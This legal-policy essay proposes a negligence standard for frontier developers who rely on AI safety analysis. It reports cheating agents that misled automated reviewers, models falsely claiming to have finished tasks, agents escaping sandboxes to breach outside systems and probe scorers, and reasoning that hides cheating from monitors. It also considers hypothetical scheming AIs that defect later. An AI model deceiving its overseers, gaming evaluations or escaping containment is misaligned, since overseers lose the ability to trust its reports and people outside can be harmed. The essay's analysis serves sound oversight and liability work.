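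A second AI analysis adds less assurance when it tends to miss the same flaws as the first. Suppose an analyst misses 10% of dangerous flaws. If a second analyst also misses 10% and its errors are independent of the first's, both miss 1% of the flaws. If the second instead misses 70% of the flaws the first missed, both miss 7%. A safety case that assumed independence and multiplied the two error rates would understate the share of missed flaws sevenfold.

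Chen and colleagues used Opus 4.8 to propose the repairs, check the code before each experiment and review the transcripts that an automated monitor had flagged for cheating. This monitoring detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), but it may have missed some, especially if Opus 4.8 tends to judge its own shortcuts acceptable. The operating system also kept the hidden benchmark out of the agents' reach, and this safeguard did not depend on the model's assessment of its own conduct.

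A shared flaw can also spread to other models through training, whereas a faulty sepsis alarm harms the patients on its ward but its output isn't used to train later alarms. According to IT之家, OpenAI wants its training systems to record where anyone has used a misaligned model's output, for example to generate data or grade other models, so that staff can undo the effects.

### Analysts with reason to mislead

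VitalSign gained nothing by staying silent, but an AI analyst can have a reason to mislead, in the limited sense that a misleading report may serve its aims better than an accurate one. This can happen without consciousness or malice if training rewarded reports that got approved, or left the AI with some other aim that an honest report would obstruct.

There is some small-scale evidence of this. Most of the 39 cheating cases were simple, such as resubmitting an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. But in eight, the agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a prohibited step. None of these eight attempts reached the top three in its ranking. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a system more intent on reward could manipulate evaluations or report only its favorable results.

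A good track record is weaker evidence of reliability if an AI analyst may be deceptive. If an ordinary faulty tool is wrong in 10% of its conclusions, someone who checks ten of them has a 65% chance of finding at least one error. This calculation assumes that the tool's errors don't depend on which conclusions are checked, as a hospital can reasonably assume of a sepsis alarm whose charts are audited. But an AI analyst that could predict which conclusions would be checked could be accurate on those and misleading elsewhere, so even a large number of checks would find no errors.

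One safeguard is to read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down a plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating could remove the plan from the text without stopping the cheating. This helps explain why the company advises in its guidelines against showing a model's reasoning to automated graders. A developer that ignored this advice might see no sign of cheating in the transcripts of a model that still cheats.

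Developers' own research and guidelines treat misleading behavior by AI models as a risk that needs controls. Developers could still argue that nobody has shown a frontier model deceiving its maker into an unsafe release, and that courts do not hold people liable for remote possibilities. Their research and guidelines weaken this defense when an AI analyst's favorable report is the main reason for a release. The defense has more force when the analyst only sorts transcripts for people to read.

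### The 2026 incidents

By the end of July 2026, developers also knew that their agents could reach real systems during tests. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that month that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mostly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

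OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports. It also tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). On September 20, another of its models, still in training, used a network configuration error to get limited internet access. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

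These incidents make further break-ins by agents foreseeable, even to rivals that had no such incidents, because the disclosures were public. A company that trusted its sandbox in May 2026 could still say that it knew of no comparable breach, unless its own logs already recorded one. A family whose relative died in a biological weapon attack would need other evidence that the harm was foreseeable, such as the developer's own assessment of that risk.

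## A standard of care for relying on AI safety analysis

No court appears to have decided whether a frontier developer was careless to trust an AI safety analysis. A judge facing that question would reason from cases about nurses, pilots, tug owners and ordinary software. Those cases support an eight-step standard that begins when the developer defines its decision and continues after it releases the model. The standard is an inference from existing law, so a court could reject any part of it.

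Suppose a developer wants to sell businesses access to a new model. The developer worries that the model might break into outside computer systems, as other companies' agents did in 2026. An AI analyst has examined the model and reports no sign of such behavior.

### The decision and the analyst's job

The developer should first write down exactly what it is deciding and the worst harm that could follow if the analysis is wrong. Hand's formula requires an estimate of the loss, which depends on the decision. If 50 employees use the model on computers without internet access, a mistake may take a few days to repair. If thousands of businesses connect it to their own systems, the same mistake could shut down hospitals. If anyone can download the model, the developer cannot take it back. A developer that doubts the analysis can therefore choose a more limited release, such as a trial with ten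 customers.

Managers fail this step if they obtain an analysis for internal testing and later use it to justify a public release. A court can check this by comparing the purpose stated in the analysis with the decision it was used to justify.

Next, the developer has to specify the analyst's intended use. In *Sampson*, the widow's expert said that the clinic had screened a 29-year-old man with a program built for people in their fifties. An AI analyst can likewise be good at one task and poor at another. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, which do not. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on a small, safe model reveals about a large,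 dangerous one, or combining dozens of results into a single estimate of risk.

The developer can ask the analyst to count break-ins in 10,000 test transcripts, to search for ways of provoking them, or to conclude whether the model is safe to sell. Each job is harder to validate than the one before. The experiments by Chen and colleagues support using AI on known faults that have good tests, but Kirgis and colleagues found that agents did badly on open-ended research. If the analyst reports "no break-ins in 10,000 tests" and the board's summary reads "the model is safe", someone has treated the analyst's count as a conclusion about safety, which nobody validated the analyst to give.

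### Testing the analyst with planted faults

A hospital can test a diagnostic tool on patients whose diagnoses it already knows, but a developer has few models with known faults and has to create more. It can train copies of a model to misbehave in particular ways, mix them with sound copies, and check which ones the analyst catches.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring a particular country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

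The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation and in 58.0% using its best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue. The result depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it, but the tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. A developer that planted faults only through documents could truthfully advertise a high detection rate for an analyst that would miss many other faults.

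These figures may be too low for a current analyst, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. But they are also inflated, because its instructions told it that there was a planted behavior to find, a hint that an analyst working on a real release doesn't have. The developer therefore needs to include sound copies among those the analyst examines, which also show how often the analyst raises false alarms.

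A developer can choose how many faults to plant, what kinds and how subtle, so a court should ask whether it chose easy ones. The closest precedent is Boeing's simulator tests, which left out the other alarms. If results vary widely between kinds of fault, the average probably means little.

### A check with different weaknesses

A developer also needs a check on its AI analyst that is as independent as the pilots' chart at Cali or a lawyer's legal database. The check could be another company's model, human experts who repeat part of the work, or technical limits that hold however the model behaves.

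Another company's model may be the cheapest choice, but it often adds little. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 1 would mean that they always erred together. Human forecasters typically have correlations between 0.1 and 0.3. If three forecasters are equally good and each pair has an error correlation of r, averaging their forecasts leaves this fraction of the error variance:

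(1 + 2r) ÷ 3

When three models' forecasts have errors with a correlation of 0.77, averaging them leaves 85% of the error variance of a single forecast. At 0.2, a typical correlation for human forecasters, 47% remains. Forecasting differs from safety analysis and the models tested were old, but newer models' errors may be more correlated. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

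Using several different methods can matter more than choosing the one with the best average. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator summaries of audits by Petri, the investigator's overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. But it identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, while it identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60. A developer that kept only the method with the higher average would lose most of the successes on overly deferential models.

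Separate pieces of evidence can also share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest a model is safe. If all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory is wrong, all ten papers can be wrong. Engineers who write safety cases sometimes draw a network of such dependencies, which at least makes the known ones visible.

The developer can measure how often two reviews miss the same faults by planting faults subtle enough that the original analyst misses some. Suppose it plants 100 and the analyst misses 20. If a second reviewer catches 18 of those 20, the two have largely different weaknesses. If the second reviewer catches only 8, it misses 60% of what the analyst missed. Twenty cases give only a rough estimate, but without one the developer has little basis for calling the second review independent.

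### Stopping, refusing and recording

American Airlines' rule against descending without a known position gave the Cali pilots a clear point to stop. A developer should likewise decide, before it sees the analysis, which warning signs to watch for and how it will respond to each. It might pause if the model recognizes more than a tenth of its tests, or if human experts who repeat a sample of the analyst's work often reach different conclusions.

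Another useful sign is a claim that the logs don't support. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. Comparing an analyst's claims with its logs takes little effort. If staff move a threshold after the model crosses it, the developer has abandoned this step.

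Someone then has to be able to refuse the release, which takes more preparation than the 20-minute talk in *Van Gorkom*. At three minutes a page, a 400-page analysis takes 20 hours to read, so a head of safety who receives it the day before release can't review it. She also needs authority, so her pay should not depend on the launch and she should be able to go directly to the board. If the developer gives several people a veto, as OpenAI's guidelines propose, each may assume that another has read the analysis closely.

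A reviewer who has approved 30 analyses in a row may have stopped reading them, or all 30 may have been good. The developer can find out which by occasionally inserting a serious error into an analysis, as Pesapane's team did with the radiologists. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar exercise in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

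A developer that loses its records may lose the benefit of the doubt. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a goldsmith kept the jewel from a ring that a chimney sweep's boy had found. He did not produce it in court, so the judge told the jury to assume that it had been of the finest quality. Berz draws on this case and *Keefe* to argue that a party who uses a black box may not be allowed "to hide inside it". The developer should keep enough records for an outside expert to repeat the analysis, including the exact versions of the model and the analyst, the prompts, the objections and the reasons for its decision. It should also keep every run, including discarded ones, because a good result is weaker evidence if it is the best of 40.

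Finally, the developer has to reopen its decision after an incident or a significant change. The 737 MAX kept flying for more than four months after the Lion Air crash, although that crash was evidence against Boeing's assumption about pilots. Developers change models too often to repeat the whole analysis each time, but they could rerun the planted-fault tests after small changes and redo the analysis after large ones, such as giving the model new tools. A developer should also reopen its decision after an incident at a rival that relied on similar safeguards. It has plainly failed at this step if customers are using version 3 of a model and the analysis describes version 1.

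### When a second review is worth its cost

Invented figures show how these steps fit into Hand's formula. Suppose the analyst catches all 60 faults that the developer planted. If it really missed a fraction m of such faults, the chance of 60 catches in a row would be

(1 − m)^60

This falls to 5% when m is about 4.9%. If real faults resemble planted ones, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the analyst misses at most about 5% of faults.

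Suppose also that two of the developer's last ten models had serious faults, so it puts the chance for this one at 20%. Releasing a faulty model would cause $500 million in harm. The expected loss from relying on the analyst alone is

20% × 5% × $500 million = $5 million

The developer could buy a second review for $3 million. An independent review would miss 10% of the faults that the analyst missed. An overlapping review, perhaps by a similar model, would miss 60% of them. The table also gives the figures for a loss a hundred times larger.

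| Review | Expected loss if the harm is $500 million | Expected loss if the harm is $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| AI analyst alone | $5 million | $500 million |
| With an overlapping review | $3 million | $300 million |
| With an independent review | $0.5 million | $50 million |

For the smaller harm, the independent review saves $4.5 million and costs $3 million, so Hand's formula requires it. The overlapping review saves only $2 million, so a developer doesn't have to buy it. A jury might consider the overlapping review responsible, even though it would cost more than it saves.

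For the larger harm, even the overlapping review reduces the expected loss by $200 million. A developer could not defend omitting both reviews, and it could hardly defend choosing the overlapping one when the much better independent review has the same price. The independent review still leaves $50 million of expected loss, so the developer should also take a $20 million precaution that halves the remaining risk, such as a smaller initial release. The overlapping review is worth its price when the harm exceeds $750 million, and the independent review is worth it when the harm exceeds about $333 million.

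The developer's lawyer would object that the 5% is an upper limit, not a best guess. If every miss rate had seemed equally likely before the test, the expected rate after 60 catches would be about 1.6%. The expected loss would then be $1.6 million, and even the independent review would cost more than it saved.

A court has some reason to use the ceiling anyway, because the developer decided how many faults to plant. If it had planted 300 and the analyst had caught them all, the ceiling would be 1% and the expected loss at most $1 million. If the extra 240 faults cost $1 million to make and test, planting them would have been better value than either review. A developer that stopped at 60 to save money therefore has a weak argument for using a figure below the ceiling.

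### Overriding a warning

The analyst may instead report that the model is dangerous. Managers who have spent a year and a lot of money on the model will want to find a mistake in that report, and sometimes it will contain one.

Suppose the analyst flags 95% of seriously faulty models and 30% of sound ones. Among 100 models like this one, 20 are faulty and 80 are sound, so the analyst flags 19 faulty models and 24 sound ones. A flagged model therefore has a 44% chance of being faulty. Releasing it without investigating further would create an expected loss of about $221 million, and a two-week investigation would cost a small fraction of that. The developer would almost certainly be careless if it overrode the warning without investigating.

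If the analyst flags 90% of sound models, a flag is much weaker evidence of a fault. The analyst would flag 91 of the 100 models, and 19 of those, or 21%, would be faulty. The developer can reasonably say that the warning added nothing. But the developer then has no useful analysis, and the original 20% risk is a reason not to release the model.

Pilots must obey a collision warning because engineers have measured how many lives obedience saves. Developers have no comparable figures, so a rule that they must always obey the analyst would go too far. Berz's approach to diagnostic tools fits better. The developer may override a warning for a specific reason that someone has verified, such as that the analyst tested an earlier version or scored a refused request as a successful attack. A general objection like "We disagree with the methodology" is not enough, just as it is not enough for a doctor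 to close an alert by selecting a stock phrase from a menu.

Rerunning the analysis until it clears the model is worse than giving no reason. If the analyst mistakenly clears a faulty model in 10% of runs, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten runs will clear it. The developer should count all the runs, and a plaintiff should ask to see them.

A developer that overrides a correct warning may also face a hostile jury, as Bernstein's experiment on missed diagnoses suggests.

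### Faults that nobody planted

The weakest assumption in the worked example is that real faults resemble planted ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a reason to doubt it. In a study of 33 models, each trained for one narrow purpose, an AI agent could often work out the purpose by comparing the model's internal activity with the original model's. The researchers concluded that these traces were artificially strong, because ordinary training mixes many aims and leaves fainter signals. An analyst could therefore learn to recognize signs that a fault was planted and still miss one that arose by accident.

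In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a problem he calls "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers want a model to refuse a catastrophic option when it really has one, but they can't safely give it one to see what it does. A planted fault that appears only in harmless settings may be a poor guide to what happens when the catastrophic option is real.

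If the analyst misses 5% of planted faults but 40% of real ones, the expected loss is $40 million instead of the $5 million estimated from the planted faults. Even the overlapping review would then save $16 million and be worth buying.

Developers can narrow the gap by mixing as much unrelated material as possible into the training of faulty models, as the same researchers recommend. Developers could also hold back real faults discovered in earlier models and test the analyst on those. A developer without good evidence for a low miss rate should use a higher one in the formula, so the remaining uncertainty counts against it. Planted faults are still worth using, since an analyst that misses them is unlikely to do better with real ones.

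### Work that people cannot check

Bowkis and colleagues raise a harder objection. AI agents might do research so complex that no human can tell whether it is right, and the agents could unintentionally mislead their developers. Training rewards work that human reviewers approve, so the remaining errors tend to be ones reviewers don't notice. Some may be unlike any human error. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested. In most sciences a later experiment would expose a mistake, but a developer may release a dangerous model before anyone runs that experiment.

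People can rely on work they can't follow without being negligent, as doctors do when they use validated laboratory tests. If nobody can validate an AI analyst for a certain job, its favorable report should not lower the developer's estimate of the risk. In the worked example, the expected loss would return to 20% of $500 million, or $100 million.

Several proposals describe how developers might come to trust AI with alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that developers should begin with research they can check by experiment or formal proof. They could have AI do much of this research and use the results to build better ways of evaluating the conceptual research that nobody can check directly. In effect, developers would gradually widen the analyst's intended use, with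 validation at each stage.

He treats scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues an aim of its own, as a separate obstacle. A contributor to the discussion of Joshua Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025) imagines an AI that plans to perform six-month tasks safely and then defect when someone asks it to build its successor. The contributor thinks developers might be able to detect such a plan. If they couldn't, years of good work on smaller tasks would be misleading evidence about how the AI would build its successor.

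In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, sets out more detailed criteria for letting AI systems do virtually all the work of building safer successors and managing the risks. The systems would have to be free of scheming, accept correction and shutdown, and have good judgment on questions where feedback is poor. As a rough target, Redwood suggests the result should be as acceptable as if "relatively virtuous safety researchers" were doing the work.

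It proposes several tests. Developers could have the AI work in a field that humans understand well, such as string theory, after removing the known answers from its training data. They could ask it to reproduce unpublished research, or give it apparent opportunities to cheat. They could also train it with deliberately weakened oversight and then grade it with better oversight, to learn whether it has merely absorbed its overseers' mistakes. If its work is much worse than the weaker overseers believed, stronger overseers may be fooled in the same way on harder tasks.

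Redwood expects these tests to be useful but not to give a high level of assurance. Bowkis and colleagues explain part of the problem. Developers can train an AI on tasks they can check and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't, but they can't measure whether it does without some way of grading the harder tasks.

Redwood also discusses partial deference, in which developers trust AI on some tasks and keep control of others. This is compatible with ordinary negligence law if the developer has validated the AI on the tasks it hands over. Full deference would be very hard to defend today, because no developer could give a court even a rough error rate. Redwood tentatively estimates that, given a good start, the AI systems would have a more than 90% chance of managing the risks, but a several percent chance of failure would still be very large for a loss on this scale.

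Redwood's case for full deference assumes a rush in which nobody can get more time. Courts judge people more leniently in an emergency, but usually not if they helped create it. A developer that cited a race with its rivals would have to explain why it was in the race. It might reply that stopping alone would have left AI development to someone less careful. That argument could influence a legislature more than a judge, who has to decide whether this defendant was careless toward this victim.

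### Strict liability and losses too large to pay

Under a negligence standard, victims bear some losses when the developer has taken reasonable care. In the worked example, a developer that bought the independent review took reasonable care, so it would owe nothing if the remaining $0.5 million risk led to harm. Gabriel Weil thinks the developer should pay anyway. In *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It*, he compares frontier AI with dynamite and pet tigers. Blasting and keeping wild animals are traditional examples of strict liability, under which people must compensate those they injure even if they took every precaution.

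Weil's best argument for strict liability, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), is that negligence would require only well-established safety practices. Those may not be enough, because nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. A developer that had to pay for every injury would have a reason to invent better precautions. Courts would also find strict liability easier to apply, because they would not have to decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field.

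Hand's reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper* partly answers Weil's argument, since a court can require a precaution that the industry has neglected. But the radio receivers in that case already existed. A plaintiff can't easily prove that a developer was careless for not discovering a new method, so Weil's argument is stronger on this point.

Strict liability does not solve the problem of a loss that exceeds the developer's assets. The developer's inability to pay does not change the standard of care, because Hand's formula uses the whole loss. Weil proposes punitive damages after near misses. In his example, an AI system deceives people into joining a drug trial, which injures 100 of them at a cost of $100,000 each. The jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims would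 receive $20 million in punitive damages.

That award would be 200 times the compensation, and Weil acknowledges that American courts are reluctant to approve such high multiples. Courts also generally require proof of malice or recklessness. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules. He also concedes that the approach fails if smaller accidents are unlikely to precede a catastrophe, because there would be no near misses to punish.

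Compulsory insurance may be more practical. Weil proposes that developers carry coverage that increases with their models' dangerous capabilities, and Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) shows that this was still part of his framework that February. An insurer would have to set a price before release, so it would want to know how the developer had tested its analyst and whether the second review was independent. Those questions would matter as much under strict liability as under negligence. Customers can apply some pressure without a new law. Mello and Guha suggest that hospitals write minimum insurance requirements into their contracts with AI developers, and other businesses could do the same.

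Courts could extend strict liability to frontier AI by treating it as an abnormally dangerous activity, but a plaintiff today should not expect them to. Berz thinks broad changes to the rules on causation or on sharing losses would probably need legislation. She mentions no-fault compensation schemes as one possibility where tracing an injury to a particular party is impracticable.

### Compulsory outside review

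A developer that follows all eight steps still judges its own work. It decides which faults to plant, chooses the second reviewer and employs the person who can refuse. It also profits from the release. Supporters of compulsory outside review argue that no internal procedure can remove this conflict, and that a lawsuit comes only after someone is hurt. In his article, Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who, by his account, regard tort law mainly as a way to fill the gap until governments regulate frontier AI.

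Outside reviewers can also plant faults that the developer doesn't know about. Using the same faults at several companies would give courts a comparison that no single developer can supply. Outside reviewers may also notice missing arguments, as METR did in Anthropic's risk report.

Weil replies that government agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies do, and that rules are better at spreading established practices than at producing new ones. The first point is weaker against independent reviewers with full access than against an agency writing rules from a distance. A bigger limitation is that reviewers can examine only some decisions. Developers rely on AI analysis every day to filter transcripts and approve training data, and they could not send each choice to an outside body. An outside reviewer may also use the same kind of AI analyst and miss the same faults.

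Negligence law can sometimes require outside review even without a statute. If a $3 million review by independent experts would prevent even a small part of a $50 billion loss, a developer that skipped it would probably be in breach. A statute would still help, because it would apply before anyone was injured and to every competitor at once.

### The standard as a shield

Developers might treat the eight steps as a form to fill in. A company could plant 60 easy faults, hire a friendly reviewer, name an overworked executive and then show the completed form to a jury. The more closely a court followed a fixed list, the more the form would help the company.

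A court should treat each completed step as evidence of care and ask what the developer learned from it. Boeing, for example, kept to the official four-second guideline despite a much worse result in its own test. A company that found nothing wrong in five years of planted-fault tests should have made the tests harder. It should also have kept the planted faults out of its analysts' training data, because an analyst trained on them will pass the tests without being any better at finding new faults.

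Under a flexible standard, a developer can't be certain in advance that it has done enough. Regulators could reduce this uncertainty by publishing minimum numbers and kinds of planted faults and revising them each year. Meeting the minimum should help the developer in court without settling the case, as following NICE guidance does for a doctor.

### Refusing to rely on AI at all

The paper by Bowkis and colleagues offers the best support for a rule against relying on AI safety analysis. If the surviving errors are the ones people can't see, and all the evidence shares the same hidden weaknesses, more analysis may only make a developer more confident. Bowkis and colleagues do not argue for such a rule. They call for research into better supervision of AI and acknowledge that human research also contains undetected errors.

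A complete ban on relying on AI safety analysis would make some disasters more likely. A developer that switched off its AI monitors to avoid relying on them would miss attacks that its human staff had no time to look for. A court could find that careless for the same reason that failing to use an effective diagnostic tool can be careless.

Under a narrower rule that is easier to defend, a developer can use AI widely to find faults while giving little weight to AI assurances that none remain. People can usually confirm a fault that an AI analyst reports by reproducing the behavior, so relying on the report as a reason to investigate carries little risk, but they have nothing to reproduce when the analyst reports that no fault exists. If the worst harm is very large, the analyst's assurance is the main reason to proceed, and no independent check is available, the reasonable decision is to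 wait or make a smaller release.
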